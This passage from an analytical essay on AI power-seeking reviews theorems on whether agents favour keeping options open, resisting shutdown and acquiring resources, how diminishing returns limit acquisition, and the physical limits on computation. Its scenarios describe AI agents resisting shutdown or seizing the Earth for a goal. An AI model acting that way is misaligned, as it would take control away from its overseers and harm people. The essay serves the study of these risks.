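| 0.9 | none | none | 100 | 50 | 4 of 6 |
| 0.9 | 3 years | none | 73 | 50 | 4 of 6 |
| 0.9 | none | 30 | 70 | 50 | 4 of 6 |
| 0.9 | 3 years | 30 | 43 | 50 | 2 of 6 |
| 0.99 | 3 years | 30 | 940 | 500 | 4 of 6 |
| 0.9 | none | 110 | −10 | 50 | 0 of 6 |

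At γ = 0.9, the three-year delay and the 30-point fee reverse the count only when combined. At γ = 0.99, they have little effect.

None of this contradicts the theorems, because their conditions exclude such cases. When γ is below 1, the larger branch must contain a step-for-step copy of the smaller one, and a branch whose rewards start seven years late contains no such copy. When γ equals 1, the agent maximises its average reward over infinitely many steps, so a finite delay or fee has no effect on the average. The model also has no natural way to represent a fee that applies whatever the agent's goal. Rewards belong to states, and the proof shuffles them among states, so a low reward representing the fee at the quarry gate would move to another state.

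Turner and colleagues show that if an action leads to strictly more power at γ = 1, it also does so at discount factors close enough to 1. How close depends on the environment. In the example, γ must be at least about 0.906 for a seven-year delay and about 0.99993 for a 10,000-year delay. At the other extreme, γ = 0, the agent cares only about the next state. If the rewards of different states are independent draws from one distribution, each branch is equally likely to be best, however many options lie beyond it.

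Adding options does not make up for a long delay. Suppose again that rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, and that the quarry leads to *n* possible structures after a delay that shrinks their value by the factor γᵈ. The share of goals for which the quarry is the better choice is then γᵈ × *n*/(*n* + 1). With two structures and no delay, this gives the familiar two-thirds. With a million structures and a seven-year delay at γ = 0.9, it gives just under 48 per cent. The best of many draws can't exceed 1, so going from one option to two raises average attainable value by 1/6, while going from 99 to 100 raises it by about 1/10,000. Extra options would add more if rewards had no upper limit, but the definition of power that Turner and colleagues use assumes bounded rewards.

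Even a very patient agent may turn down extra options. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one route leads to three possible final states and a more direct route leads to only two of them. The longer route gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because an agent that prefers one of the two shared states has no reason to take it. Their measure of power averages over many goals, while an actual agent has its own. An agent that already knows which structure it wants and how to build it gains nothing from being able to build others.

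### Agents that are trained or imperfect

Real systems rarely find the best possible policy, so a theorem about optimal policies may not apply to them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption of optimality with *retargetability*, which roughly means that changing a procedure's settings can redirect its choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. If every setting that leads to the smaller set has *n* distinct rearrangements that lead to the larger set, and no two settings share a rearrangement, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller one. Even a rule that reads a number from 1 to 6 and picks the smaller set only on a 1 is retargetable, though a rule that always picks the smaller set is not.

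Delay and effort matter here because they can limit what the settings change. With the seven-year delay, four goals lead to the bridge and two to the quarry, so the required pairing doesn't exist and the theorem doesn't apply. The effort of discovering an option can also limit what the settings change. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. DQN, an early deep-learning system for such games, explored too poorly to leave the first room, so no rearrangement of the rewards for items could send it elsewhere. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms finds a sword there, and swapping the rewards for the key and the sword then makes it leave the first room. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable. However, when they analyse agents that care only about the screen at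 step 1,000, the journey to that screen doesn't count against the agent.

Another objection is that developers don't pick goals at random. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore count only the goals under which an agent's behaviour in training was optimal. These goals can still differ in the value they give to states the agent didn't encounter in training. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the end of a level might have learned to seek either the coin or the end of the level. They then consider a new situation in which the agent can accept shutdown or carry on. If it can reach *n* suitable states to which it can keep returning, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit its training favour carrying on, which is at least 90 per cent when there are nine such states.

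A state is suitable only if the agent's expected number of visits to it, discounted for delay, exceeds one. If the agent arrives *d* steps late and then stays for good, this number is γᵈ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 a state is still suitable after a delay of 21 steps, while at γ = 0.5 a single step of delay disqualifies it. The threshold is this easy to meet because the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, but receives the reward for the bridge every year. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative, so continuing to run can never reduce the agent's total reward. An agent that had to pay for its own electricity could do better by stopping. They list the absence of negative rewards among the simplifying assumptions they would like later work to relax, along with the high discount factor and the random choice of a goal from those that fit the training.

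### When one acquisition rules out another

The quarry destroys the site of the bridge. If opening it left the site intact and took no time or resources, it would never be a mistake, because it would help with four goals and not hinder the other two. If it caused any delay, building the bridge straight away would be better for those two goals.

Suppose instead that the agent could already build a bridge or a mill, and that opening the quarry would replace both options with a dam or a tower. The agent would then have two options whether or not it opened the quarry. If the quarry led only to a dam, leaving it shut would be better for most goals, even though opening it would give the agent more stone. The theorems are about how many futures an agent can still bring about, and acquiring a resource increases that number only if it makes more futures possible than it rules out.

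Patience also makes some acquisitions less important. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the power of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A patient agent that could buy a warehouse just as easily next year therefore gains very little power by buying it today. This no longer holds if a rival might buy the warehouse first.

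Having more options also has drawbacks that counting states doesn't capture. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that more options take longer to consider, and that having more than others do may cause resentment and competition. Tarsney accepts that most real choices, if not all, rule out some option that another choice would have kept open.

### When near-absolute power is attainable

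Tarsney's framework drops the discounted rewards and allows any utility function over a finite set of final outcomes. A position gives an agent more power when it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probability distributions over those outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it. If it also improves on the other in every direction, as an all-purpose resource might, almost every such agent strictly prefers it and would sacrifice something or accept some risk to get it. The proof sets no minimum on that sacrifice or risk, so it could be tiny.

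Most pairs of positions are harder to compare, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions by power can predict choices without some knowledge of the agent's goals. The proof compares two positions with the same four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that likes three outcomes equally and dislikes the fourth prefers the first position, because ruling out the bad outcome guarantees a good one, while the second position gives it at most a 5/6 chance. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second position, where it can get that outcome with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3.

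This difficulty nearly disappears for an agent that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any possible outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility can do better, whatever it wants, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. How much an agent would risk for it depends on how good its prospects already are. Suppose an agent values near-absolute power at 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a failed attempt at 0. If it values its present prospects at 0.3, it should try even with a 69 per cent chance of failure. If it values them at 0.95, a 4 per cent chance of failure is enough to deter it.

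Physical and economic limits therefore affect how much convergence can predict, as well as how much an agent acquires. An agent that could at best increase its share of the world economy from 2 to 3 per cent still faces choices that power alone does not rank, like the one between a copper mine and a head start. Tarsney expects convergence to predict relatively little in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and requires an agent to give up other things it may want. Advanced agents may remain in such a world if growth is slow or defeating rivals takes a lot of resources. A limit on the total supply of energy has less effect on what convergence can predict, because an agent could still want control over everything it is physically possible to control.

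One agent can have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. In a group of friends who would each accept anyone's choice of pizza toppings, every friend has absolute power over the toppings. When agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power at least partly limits another's.

### From finding power useful to seizing it

Gallow gives examples of useful things that are not worth pursuing. Gallow does not try to become a billionaire, even though being one might help achieve many things, because the time it would take is worth more than the money and the attempt might fail. An agent whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first. In terms of the quarry example, its discount factor is so low that almost any delay rules out the larger branch.

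A common answer is that acquiring resources will cost a superintelligence much less. Gallow replies that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes low costs is already assuming something about its desires. This is only partly right. An agent's desires determine how much it minds giving up steel or time, but how much of each a mine requires depends on engineering, and a more capable agent may need less of both whatever it wants.

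Gallow also calculates what an agent would do if its desires were random and could concern both an outcome and how it came about. If the agent makes only one choice, between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them is acquiring a resource. A bias appears when there are later choices. Suppose an agent is offered a different prize on each of ten days, and taking one ends the game. It is equally likely to want any of the ten most, so it waits on the first day nine times out of ten. This agrees with Turner and colleagues' count.

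But a bias towards having further choices does not guarantee survival or wealth. In another of Gallow's cases, an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and it faces the same choice again each time it survives. All else equal, an agent that commits to a whole plan at the start is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because many more plans begin with playing. Gallow concludes that biases of this kind do not show that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence.

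Tarsney's best reply is that the argument for risk doesn't require a guarantee that the first superintelligent agent would seek power, because an even chance is already "more than enough to worry about". But the argument still requires an estimate of what such an agent would do when success is unlikely and failure would have serious consequences, which Tarsney leaves to later work.

Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorems do not show that agents would pursue power to the catastrophic degree that the argument for risk requires. The shutdown result concerns whether an agent would resist being switched off. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to seizing resources, but they give little argument for this.

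Thorstad also objects to how the theorem counts options. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it counts sheep in many different ways. Dreamland now has the most options, so by the theorem most goals favour entering it. If a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, in the shutdown case too. The objection also matters for resources, because a million slightly different arrangements of steel are a million options only for an agent that cares about the differences.

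Another objection is that rearranged goals may not be goals an agent could easily have had. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street above robbing her, and thinks this ordering is no accident. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this objection by discarding every goal that conflicts with the agent's training. But they then assume that training picks at random among the remaining goals, and Thorstad doubts that a capable learner with reasonably good training would generalise so arbitrarily. As evidence, Thorstad describes asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer. It refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise the problem, but it is weaker evidence about how a more powerful system would act over a long project.

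Joseph Carlsmith answers differently in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The argument for power-seeking rests on the usefulness of power to systems whose objectives are already faulty. It doesn't depend on an analogy with people, so AI systems' lack of our evolutionary history is no objection to it. Carlsmith allows that it may not be very hard to train systems not to seek power in unintended ways, since evolution never selected for that result. Much of the disagreement with Thorstad is therefore about how often training will leave a system without the scruples that stop most people from robbing banks.

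Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use nation-states to illustrate how slight concern for others could restrain an agent that wants power. A state that seeks power need not obliterate its competitors, because it may care at least modestly about their people.

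## Goals that gain less and less from more resources

A state may also leave its neighbours alone because it already has enough for its purposes. An AI system could stop acquiring resources for the same reason, if extra resources did less and less for its goal. But if resources became a million times easier to acquire, some agents with diminishing returns would want only a few times more of them, while others would want a million times more, depending on how quickly their returns diminish.

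### Linear, logarithmic and saturating goals

Let *R* be the resources an agent holds, *V*(*R*) their value for its final goal, and *p* the value it gives up to get one more unit. Under the marginal rule, the agent keeps acquiring resources until *V′*(*R*) falls to *p*.

If the goal is linear, so that *V*(*R*) = *R*, each unit of resources adds 1 to the value. The agent buys everything on offer when the price per unit is below 1 and nothing when it is above 1. A paperclip maximiser has a linear goal if each tonne of steel makes as many clips as the last.

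If the goal is logarithmic, with *V*(*R*) = ln *R*, each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value. The marginal return is 1/*R*, so the agent stops when this equals the price *p*, at *R* = 1/*p*. Whenever the price falls tenfold, the agent wants ten times as much, despite its diminishing returns.

A saturating goal can take the form *V*(*R*) = 1 − exp(−*R*/*R₀*). This starts at 0 and approaches 1, which stands for complete success. The constant *R₀* sets the scale: holding *R₀* achieves 63 per cent of the goal, and holding 3*R₀* achieves 95 per cent. The marginal return is exp(−*R*/*R₀*)/*R₀*, and setting it equal to the price gives the stopping point *R**:

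exp(−*R**/*R₀*) = *pR₀*, so *R** = *R₀* ln(1/(*pR₀*)).

If *pR₀* is 1 or more, even the first unit costs too much and the agent buys nothing. Below that, a tenfold fall in price adds *R₀* ln 10, or about 2.3*R₀*, to the amount the agent buys, however low the price already was. With *R₀* equal to one unit, the three agents respond to price as follows.

| Price per unit | Linear goal | Logarithmic goal | Saturating goal |
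|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | everything | 10 | 2.3 |
| 0.001 | everything | 1,000 | 6.9 |
| One millionth | everything | 1 million | 13.8 |
| One trillionth | everything | 1 trillion | 27.6 |

Bostrom expects acquisition to continue because its cost will keep declining. For the saturating agent, each tenfold fall in cost adds only another 2.3*R₀* to the amount it will acquire. If physics sets a minimum cost per unit, this agent will stop at a fairly low total, even when the minimum is tiny. The logarithmic agent will also stop, but its total could be larger than the solar system. The linear agent has no limit unless the minimum cost is above what a unit is worth to it.

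An agent with a bounded goal can still want enormous resources, because the formula sets no upper limit on *R₀*. If the agent needed the output of a whole star to get 63 per cent of what it wanted, it would still want the output of several stars.

An agent that cares only about its goal doesn't mind spending in itself, so the price *p* matters to it only if paying it leaves the goal worse served, for example by using up material or provoking others. Suppose each unit of resources the agent takes carries a small risk *r* of losing everything. The saturating agent then maximises (1 − exp(−*R*/*R₀*)) × exp(−*rR*) and stops at *R₀* ln(1 + 1/(*rR₀*)). For small risks, this is almost the earlier formula with *r* in place of *p*.

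Under this kind of risk, even the linear agent stops acquiring resources at 1/*r* units, because the more it holds, the more it has to lose. At a risk of one in a thousand per unit, it stops at 1,000 units. But the risk may shrink as the agent gets stronger, and once the linear agent has no rivals left, it has no reason to stop.

### Counting the paperclips again

A natural safeguard is to give an AI a goal it can finish, such as making exactly one million paperclips. Bostrom objects that, as with the order for 32 paperclips, the agent could never be completely certain of its count, so each further check would make success slightly more likely.

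Suppose the agent starts with a 1 per cent chance of having miscounted, and each recount removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first recount raises its chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09, and so on. If each recount also has a one-in-a-billion chance of ruining the batch, the agent stops after seven, because an eighth would be more likely to ruin the batch than to correct a miscount. If that chance is one in a trillion, it recounts ten times. The number of worthwhile recounts grows only logarithmically with their safety, so making each one a thousand times safer adds just three.

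The agent would keep checking forever only if checking took nothing away from its goal, but for this agent it may take away almost nothing. A person stops recounting because they have something better to do, but an agent that has filled its only order has no other use for its time or steel. The paperclip maker stopped at three or four collectors because building more would have meant giving up clips it could have made instead. This agent gives up no clips by checking, so its only reason to stop is that further checking could endanger the finished ones.

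Those drawbacks still matter for anything as drastic as seizing the Earth. Recounting a million clips doesn't require a planet's resources, so the agent would have reason to seize the Earth only if some further check needed that much machinery. The chance that the seizure would get the clips destroyed would also have to be smaller than the doubt it removed. After seven recounts the doubt is down to one in a billion, so an attempt with a one-in-a-million chance of getting the clips destroyed would be a thousand times too risky.

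Recounting can't correct a flaw that all the recounts share. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand doubt about what counts as a paperclip can't remove that doubt by counting, and might want a much larger computer to think the question over. If the clips have to last, the agent would also have a reason to take control, because people might one day melt them down. Guarding the clips against people may well take more resources than counting them. So Bostrom's objection shows that a finishable goal doesn't by itself guarantee that an agent will seek only limited resources. But checking its work gives the agent only a weak motive for conquest whenever conquest is dangerous to it.

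### The Riemann hypothesis machine

Proving the Riemann hypothesis is the best-known example of a goal that an agent could finish but might wreck the Earth in finishing. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Benson-Tilsen and Soares credit the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky with speculating that a machine trying to prove it might consume the Earth to build supercomputers for searching through proofs. LessWrong's wiki entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* lists Minsky only as a possible source, and in its version the machine uses up all the matter in the solar system.

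Finding a proof is a pass-or-fail goal, so more computing power helps only by raising the chance of success. If the machine can search while it builds more computers, it can stop as soon as it finds a proof. Suppose each unit of computing has the same known chance of finding the proof, 1/*R₀*. The machine then uses *R₀* units on average, and making computers cheaper doesn't raise that figure.

Uncertainty about how hard the problem is makes a large difference. Suppose the machine starts with a very uncertain estimate of about 1/*b* for the chance of success per unit. Each failure is evidence that the problem is hard. Under a standard (exponential) prior over the chance, its estimate after *R* units without success is 1/(*b* + *R*), and it gives up when this falls to the price, at *R* = 1/*p* − *b*. At a price of one trillionth, it will search through nearly a trillion units before giving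 up, about as many as the logarithmic agent would buy. A pass-or-fail goal saturates only once the agent has passed, which might never happen if the goal is to prove a false statement.

Proving the Riemann hypothesis took far less than a planet's worth of resources. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof written with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge described steering the work towards a combination of two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting, after which Claude pulled far ahead. Alpöge's timeline starts with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends with the finished argument on 16 November.

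Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026) attributes the result to patient prompting of a model that Anthropic has not released. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) relays *Quanta Magazine*'s description of months of repeated, expert-guided work. The Grey Enlightenment blog post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis…* (2026) pointed out that Alpöge had not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing infrastructure the work used. It was presumably far more than a private subscriber could afford, and the company kept serving its customers in the meantime.

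Another project from the same month shows how much the method matters. It used Lean to confirm the hypothesis for every zero up to a height of 10⁸, which took over 240,000 hours of processor time on a supercomputer, according to figures quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon. The hypothesis covers infinitely many zeros, so a machine that kept to this method could turn the whole Earth into processors and still have proved nothing. Checking Alpöge's general proof is cheap by comparison. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker accepted it after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another after little more than three minutes on 64. (These times leave out compiling the code, which the 240,000 hours include.)

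The people who checked the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis had a small version of the paperclip counter's problem. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes many bugs that people found in proof checkers during 2026 with the help of AI. Lean's developers responded by encouraging more checkers, of which there are now 36, and Breitner wrote one that comes with a proof of its own correctness. A day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the result because several checkers had accepted it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They could have written another checker to reduce the remaining doubt, but the doubt was too small to justify taking time from other mathematics.

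### What the proof changes in the argument

The proof removes one reason to expect the catastrophe, the possibility that the problem needed a planet's worth of computers. A machine that began by conquering the Earth would have wasted its effort, since existing computers were enough to find a proof. It couldn't have known this in advance. Only a week earlier, forecasters had predicted a proof in 2035, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about 2050. But a machine with nothing to lose by waiting should try the computers it has before fighting for more, however hard it thinks the problem is.

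The example was meant to illustrate how a single-minded agent would treat easily acquired resources, and we learn little about that from the proof. Claude worked under a mathematician's direction, did not have a proof as its only final goal, and, as far as anyone knows, had no realistic way to seize large amounts of matter. Both sides of the argument would therefore have predicted that it would leave the solar system intact.

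Snider (2026) argues in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* that superhuman research has arrived before broad autonomy in the real world, and that Claude worked hard for weeks without giving up or breaking into a mathematics department to look for someone else's solution. This is some evidence that a system can be very good at a hard task without grabbing resources for it. The evidence is not strong, because Snider infers good behaviour partly from the absence of news reports, and one commenter asked how this kind of research differs from real-world autonomy.

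Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects the methods to generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. In terms of the stopping rule, more capable systems would get resources with less effort, but how much more they would then take still depends on how much their goals gain from additional resources.

### What ten times the computing power buys

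Some writers argue that computing power has such poor returns that AI systems could never gain much from more of it. They draw on computational complexity theory, which studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

| Steps for a problem of size *n* grow like | Largest size with 10 times the computing | With 1 million times |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | 1,000 | 100 million |
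| *n*² | 316 | 100,000 |
| *n*³ | 215 | 10,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 103 | 119 |

In the last row, a million times the computing power makes the largest solvable problem only a fifth bigger. The technologist Ramez Naam argues that designing intelligence is probably one of the problems whose difficulty rises more steeply. Naam calculates that if the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence being designed, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

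The essayist Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that Naam's argument can't be right as it stands, because the AI could copy itself to get a successor with 100 per cent of its intelligence. Naam also assumes that computing power is fixed, but an agent facing steeply rising difficulty could acquire more of it.

Gwern then disputes each step of the argument from hard problems to weak AI. The most pessimistic results in complexity theory concern exact answers in the worst case, but agents can often make do with approximate answers or methods that work in typical cases. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard example of intractability, yet by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474 per cent of the best possible length. The theory also leaves out constant factors, so two agents facing the same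 steep growth in running time can differ a thousandfold in speed.

Gwern's most important reply for resource acquisition is that a small advantage can decide a contest. Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating was about 2882, and the best program of 2016 was rated about 3358. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94 per cent per game, counting a draw as half a win. If we ignore draws and treat that score as its chance of winning each game, the program would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Small advantages also accumulate over long tasks. An agent with a 0.1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake at each of 1,000 steps finishes 37 per cent of the time. Halving the chance of a mistake raises that to 61 per cent.

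The chess example refutes the claim that AI systems must be weak, but it doesn't show that more computing power is always worth its price. The chess program gains so much because it has an opponent and the winner takes the match. A delivery company with no competitors gains only 0.0474 per cent from a perfect route, which may cost more to find than it saves.

Steep difficulty can even lead an agent to seek more resources. An agent that can settle for a good approximation has little use for ten times the computers, but one that must have an exact answer, or must beat a rival with similar machines, may need a million times as many. Similarly, in the Bit Universe, the agent with a fixed amount of work to do burned more bits when each bit yielded less energy.

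Training an AI model also has diminishing returns. Developers usually describe them with a power law, in which a model's prediction error shrinks by a fixed proportion each time computing power rises tenfold. If the exponent is 0.05, for illustration, a tenfold rise removes about 11 per cent of the error, and halving the error takes about a million times the computing power. In the 1,000-step task, an 11 per cent cut in mistakes raises the completion rate from 37 to 41 per cent. An agent would pay for that if computers were cheap enough or the task important enough, but each further cut of 11 per cent takes ten times as much computing power as the one before.

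At the frontier, returns can be much more uneven than a power law suggests. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company used 10,000 AI agents. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account that the work took about 88 hours, plus another 17 for the Lean proof. The 88 hours amount to at most 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for a single agent. OpenAI had aimed its model at every Millennium Prize problem still open, including the Riemann hypothesis, but announced a solution to only one. Another company proved the Riemann hypothesis about ten weeks later, through expert guidance and a new combination of ideas. Without the computing figures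 for both efforts, outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference additional agents would have made up.

### Which shape do trained systems have?

Little is known about whether trained systems have linear or saturating goals, or whether they have stable goals of this kind at all. Their training offers only ambiguous evidence. For example, a model trained to write proofs is rewarded when a proof passes the checker, and it gets no extra reward for using more resources to pass. A system that came to value success on its current task would have a saturating goal, while one that came to value the total number of tasks passed would have a goal linear in tasks and could always want more computers to pass more of them.

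These possibilities are hard to distinguish from behaviour at ordinary scales, because the saturating formula is almost a straight line when *R* is much smaller than *R₀*. At a thousandth of *R₀*, it differs from that line by 0.05 per cent. Two systems could therefore act alike throughout training, where neither ever holds more than a few data centres, and want very different amounts once they could acquire a star. Krakovna and Kramar's point about goals that agree in training and differ elsewhere is especially relevant here.

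Mixed goals are harder still to detect. Suppose a system's goal is saturating except for a small linear part, so that *V*(*R*) = 1 − exp(−*R*/*R₀*) + *aR*, with *a* equal to one millionth. While a unit of resources costs noticeably more than a millionth, the linear part makes almost no difference and the system stops after a few multiples of *R₀*, but once the cost falls below a millionth, the system buys everything it can.

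## Physical limits on computation, energy supply and waste heat

Physics partly determines whether resources could ever become that cheap, and how much there would then be to buy. Erasing a bit releases a minimum amount of heat, a kilogram of matter can compute only so fast, the Sun gives out a fixed amount of energy, and a planet that has to shed too much heat becomes too hot to live on. Several of these limits restrict how much an agent can get out of what it already has, which gives it a reason to want more.

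### The least heat for erasing a bit

A computer erases a bit when it sets a memory cell to 0 regardless of whether the cell held 0 or 1. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit releases a minimum amount of heat, called the Landauer limit. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) explains that the laws of physics are one-to-one, so two different states of the world never turn into the same later state. The information in an erased cell must therefore go somewhere else, usually into the random motion of nearby molecules.

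To get the amount, suppose the surroundings could be in any of *W* microscopic states. The cell could hold 0 or 1, so the cell and its surroundings together have 2*W* possible states. After the erasure the cell has only one possible state, and since no two of the original states can merge, the surroundings must have at least 2*W*. Entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, equals *k* ln *W*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). The entropy of the surroundings therefore rises by at least

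*k* ln(2*W*) − *k* ln *W* = *k* ln 2.

Erasing one bit raises the entropy of the surroundings by at least *k* ln 2, which at temperature *T* takes at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is lower in colder surroundings, which is why some writers expect patient agents to compute later, when the universe is colder. Refrigerating a computer doesn't reduce the total energy needed. An erasure in a chamber at 3 kelvin gives off a hundredth as much heat as one at 300 kelvin, but even a perfect refrigerator uses 99 times that heat in work to pump it out into a room at 300 kelvin, so the total is the same as for an erasure at room temperature.

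Present chips use far more energy than this. Reilly and Lloyd's *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) puts the energy given off by a modern 5-nanometre transistor at about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, or 35,000 times the limit. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, compares whole AI chips with the limit. It counts floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that make up most of an AI model's work. Combining two 8-bit numbers into one loses 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. The limit is then about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Chips managed about 10¹³, leaving room for an improvement of about 6.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 3 million. Chips of the present kind seem able to achieve only about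 two of those orders.

The headroom has hardly changed since then. NVIDIA's Rubin processors went into full production in 2026, and the company lists a 100-megawatt facility with 40,000 of them at 7 × 10²⁰ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 7 × 10¹² per joule. With 4-bit numbers the figure is up to 2 × 10¹³ per joule, but operations on shorter numbers also erase fewer bits, so the physical limit on operations per joule is higher too.

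The estimates for transistors and for whole chips are consistent. At 10¹³ FLOP per joule, one FLOP uses enough energy for about 1,000 transistor operations, but Forethought counts only 10 unavoidable erasures per FLOP. Roughly two orders of magnitude of the headroom therefore come from doing more operations than necessary, and the other four and a half come from the energy each transistor wastes. The count of 10 is the least certain of these numbers. If a FLOP needed 100 erasures, the headroom would shrink by one order of magnitude.

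### Computing without erasing

Landauer's argument applies only to operations that lose information. Adding 3 and 5 loses information if the computer keeps only the 8, because many other pairs of numbers have the same sum. The logical operation AND also loses information, because three different pairs of inputs give an output of 0. Reversible computing avoids such losses. For example, the Toffoli gate takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again undoes the operation.

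In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can work this way. The computer keeps a record of its intermediate steps, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the computation backwards, which leaves the record blank again. Works in Progress' *computers of the future* compares this to a hiker retracing their steps and removing every sign of having passed.

The computer does use up the blank memory in which it stores the answer. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) point out in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* that a reversible computer with an unlimited free supply of blank memory could store any amount of new information while giving off almost no heat. But blank memory is a physical resource that somebody has to prepare. An agent that reuses a fixed amount of memory must still give off about *kT* ln 2 of heat for each bit it erases.

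Errors are a harder problem for reversible computers. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli imagined a computer made of perfectly elastic billiard balls on a frictionless table, which would need no power once it was moving. Earley (2020), in *Engines of Parsimony*, quotes Bennett's conclusion that tidal forces from turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomise the balls' motion within a few hundred collisions. A real reversible computer has to correct such errors by erasing the information about what went wrong, and this erasure releases at least the minimum heat set by Landauer's principle.

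Reilly and Lloyd calculate how much energy a reversible computer needs to correct its errors. If each operation goes wrong with a small probability ε, it adds about ε log₂(1/ε) bits of disorder, and the computer must use *kT* ln 2 of energy to remove each bit. With one error per million operations, that is about 0.00002 bits per operation, so the computer could perform up to 50,000 times as many operations per joule as one that erased a bit every time. With one error per billion, it could perform up to about 33 million times as many. However rare the errors are, the energy needed still grows in proportion to the number of operations, so even a reversible computer could not perform unlimited computation with a finite supply of energy.

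It also works best at low speeds. Most designs use adiabatic circuits, which raise and lower voltages gradually and return most of the electrical energy to the power supply. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for designing such circuits, describes energy per operation as roughly proportional to speed, so a circuit at half speed uses about half the energy per operation. Twice as many circuits at half speed would therefore match the original output using about half the power. In general, *N* circuits running at speed *s* perform *Ns* operations per second and use power proportional to *Ns*², so the total rate is proportional to √(*N* × power). An agent that couldn't get more energy could still double its computation by building four times as many circuits and running each at half speed, as long as losses that don't depend on speed remain small.

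Reversible hardware is still at the test-chip stage. In August 2025 the London company Vaire Computing tested a chip called Ice River, which used about 30 per cent less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that outside engineers found this exciting but expect the technology to take a long time to become mainstream. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen programmes that have made adiabatic test chips since the 1990s, none of which reached commercial scale. DeBenedictis mainly blames the inductors, which store the recycled energy between operations but lose too much of it. Superconducting inductors might be good enough for the small chips that control quantum computers, but a high-end AI chip would need hundreds of layers of them.

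A saving of 30 per cent is about a sixth of an order of magnitude. That leaves a chip far from the Landauer limit, but reversible logic is useful long before chips reach that limit. According to *RENESIS*, a circuit can recover its electric charge only if it undoes the computation that put the charge there, so erasing a bit wastes the transistor's whole switching energy, which is tens of thousands of times the Landauer limit of *kT* ln 2.

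### What one kilogram could do

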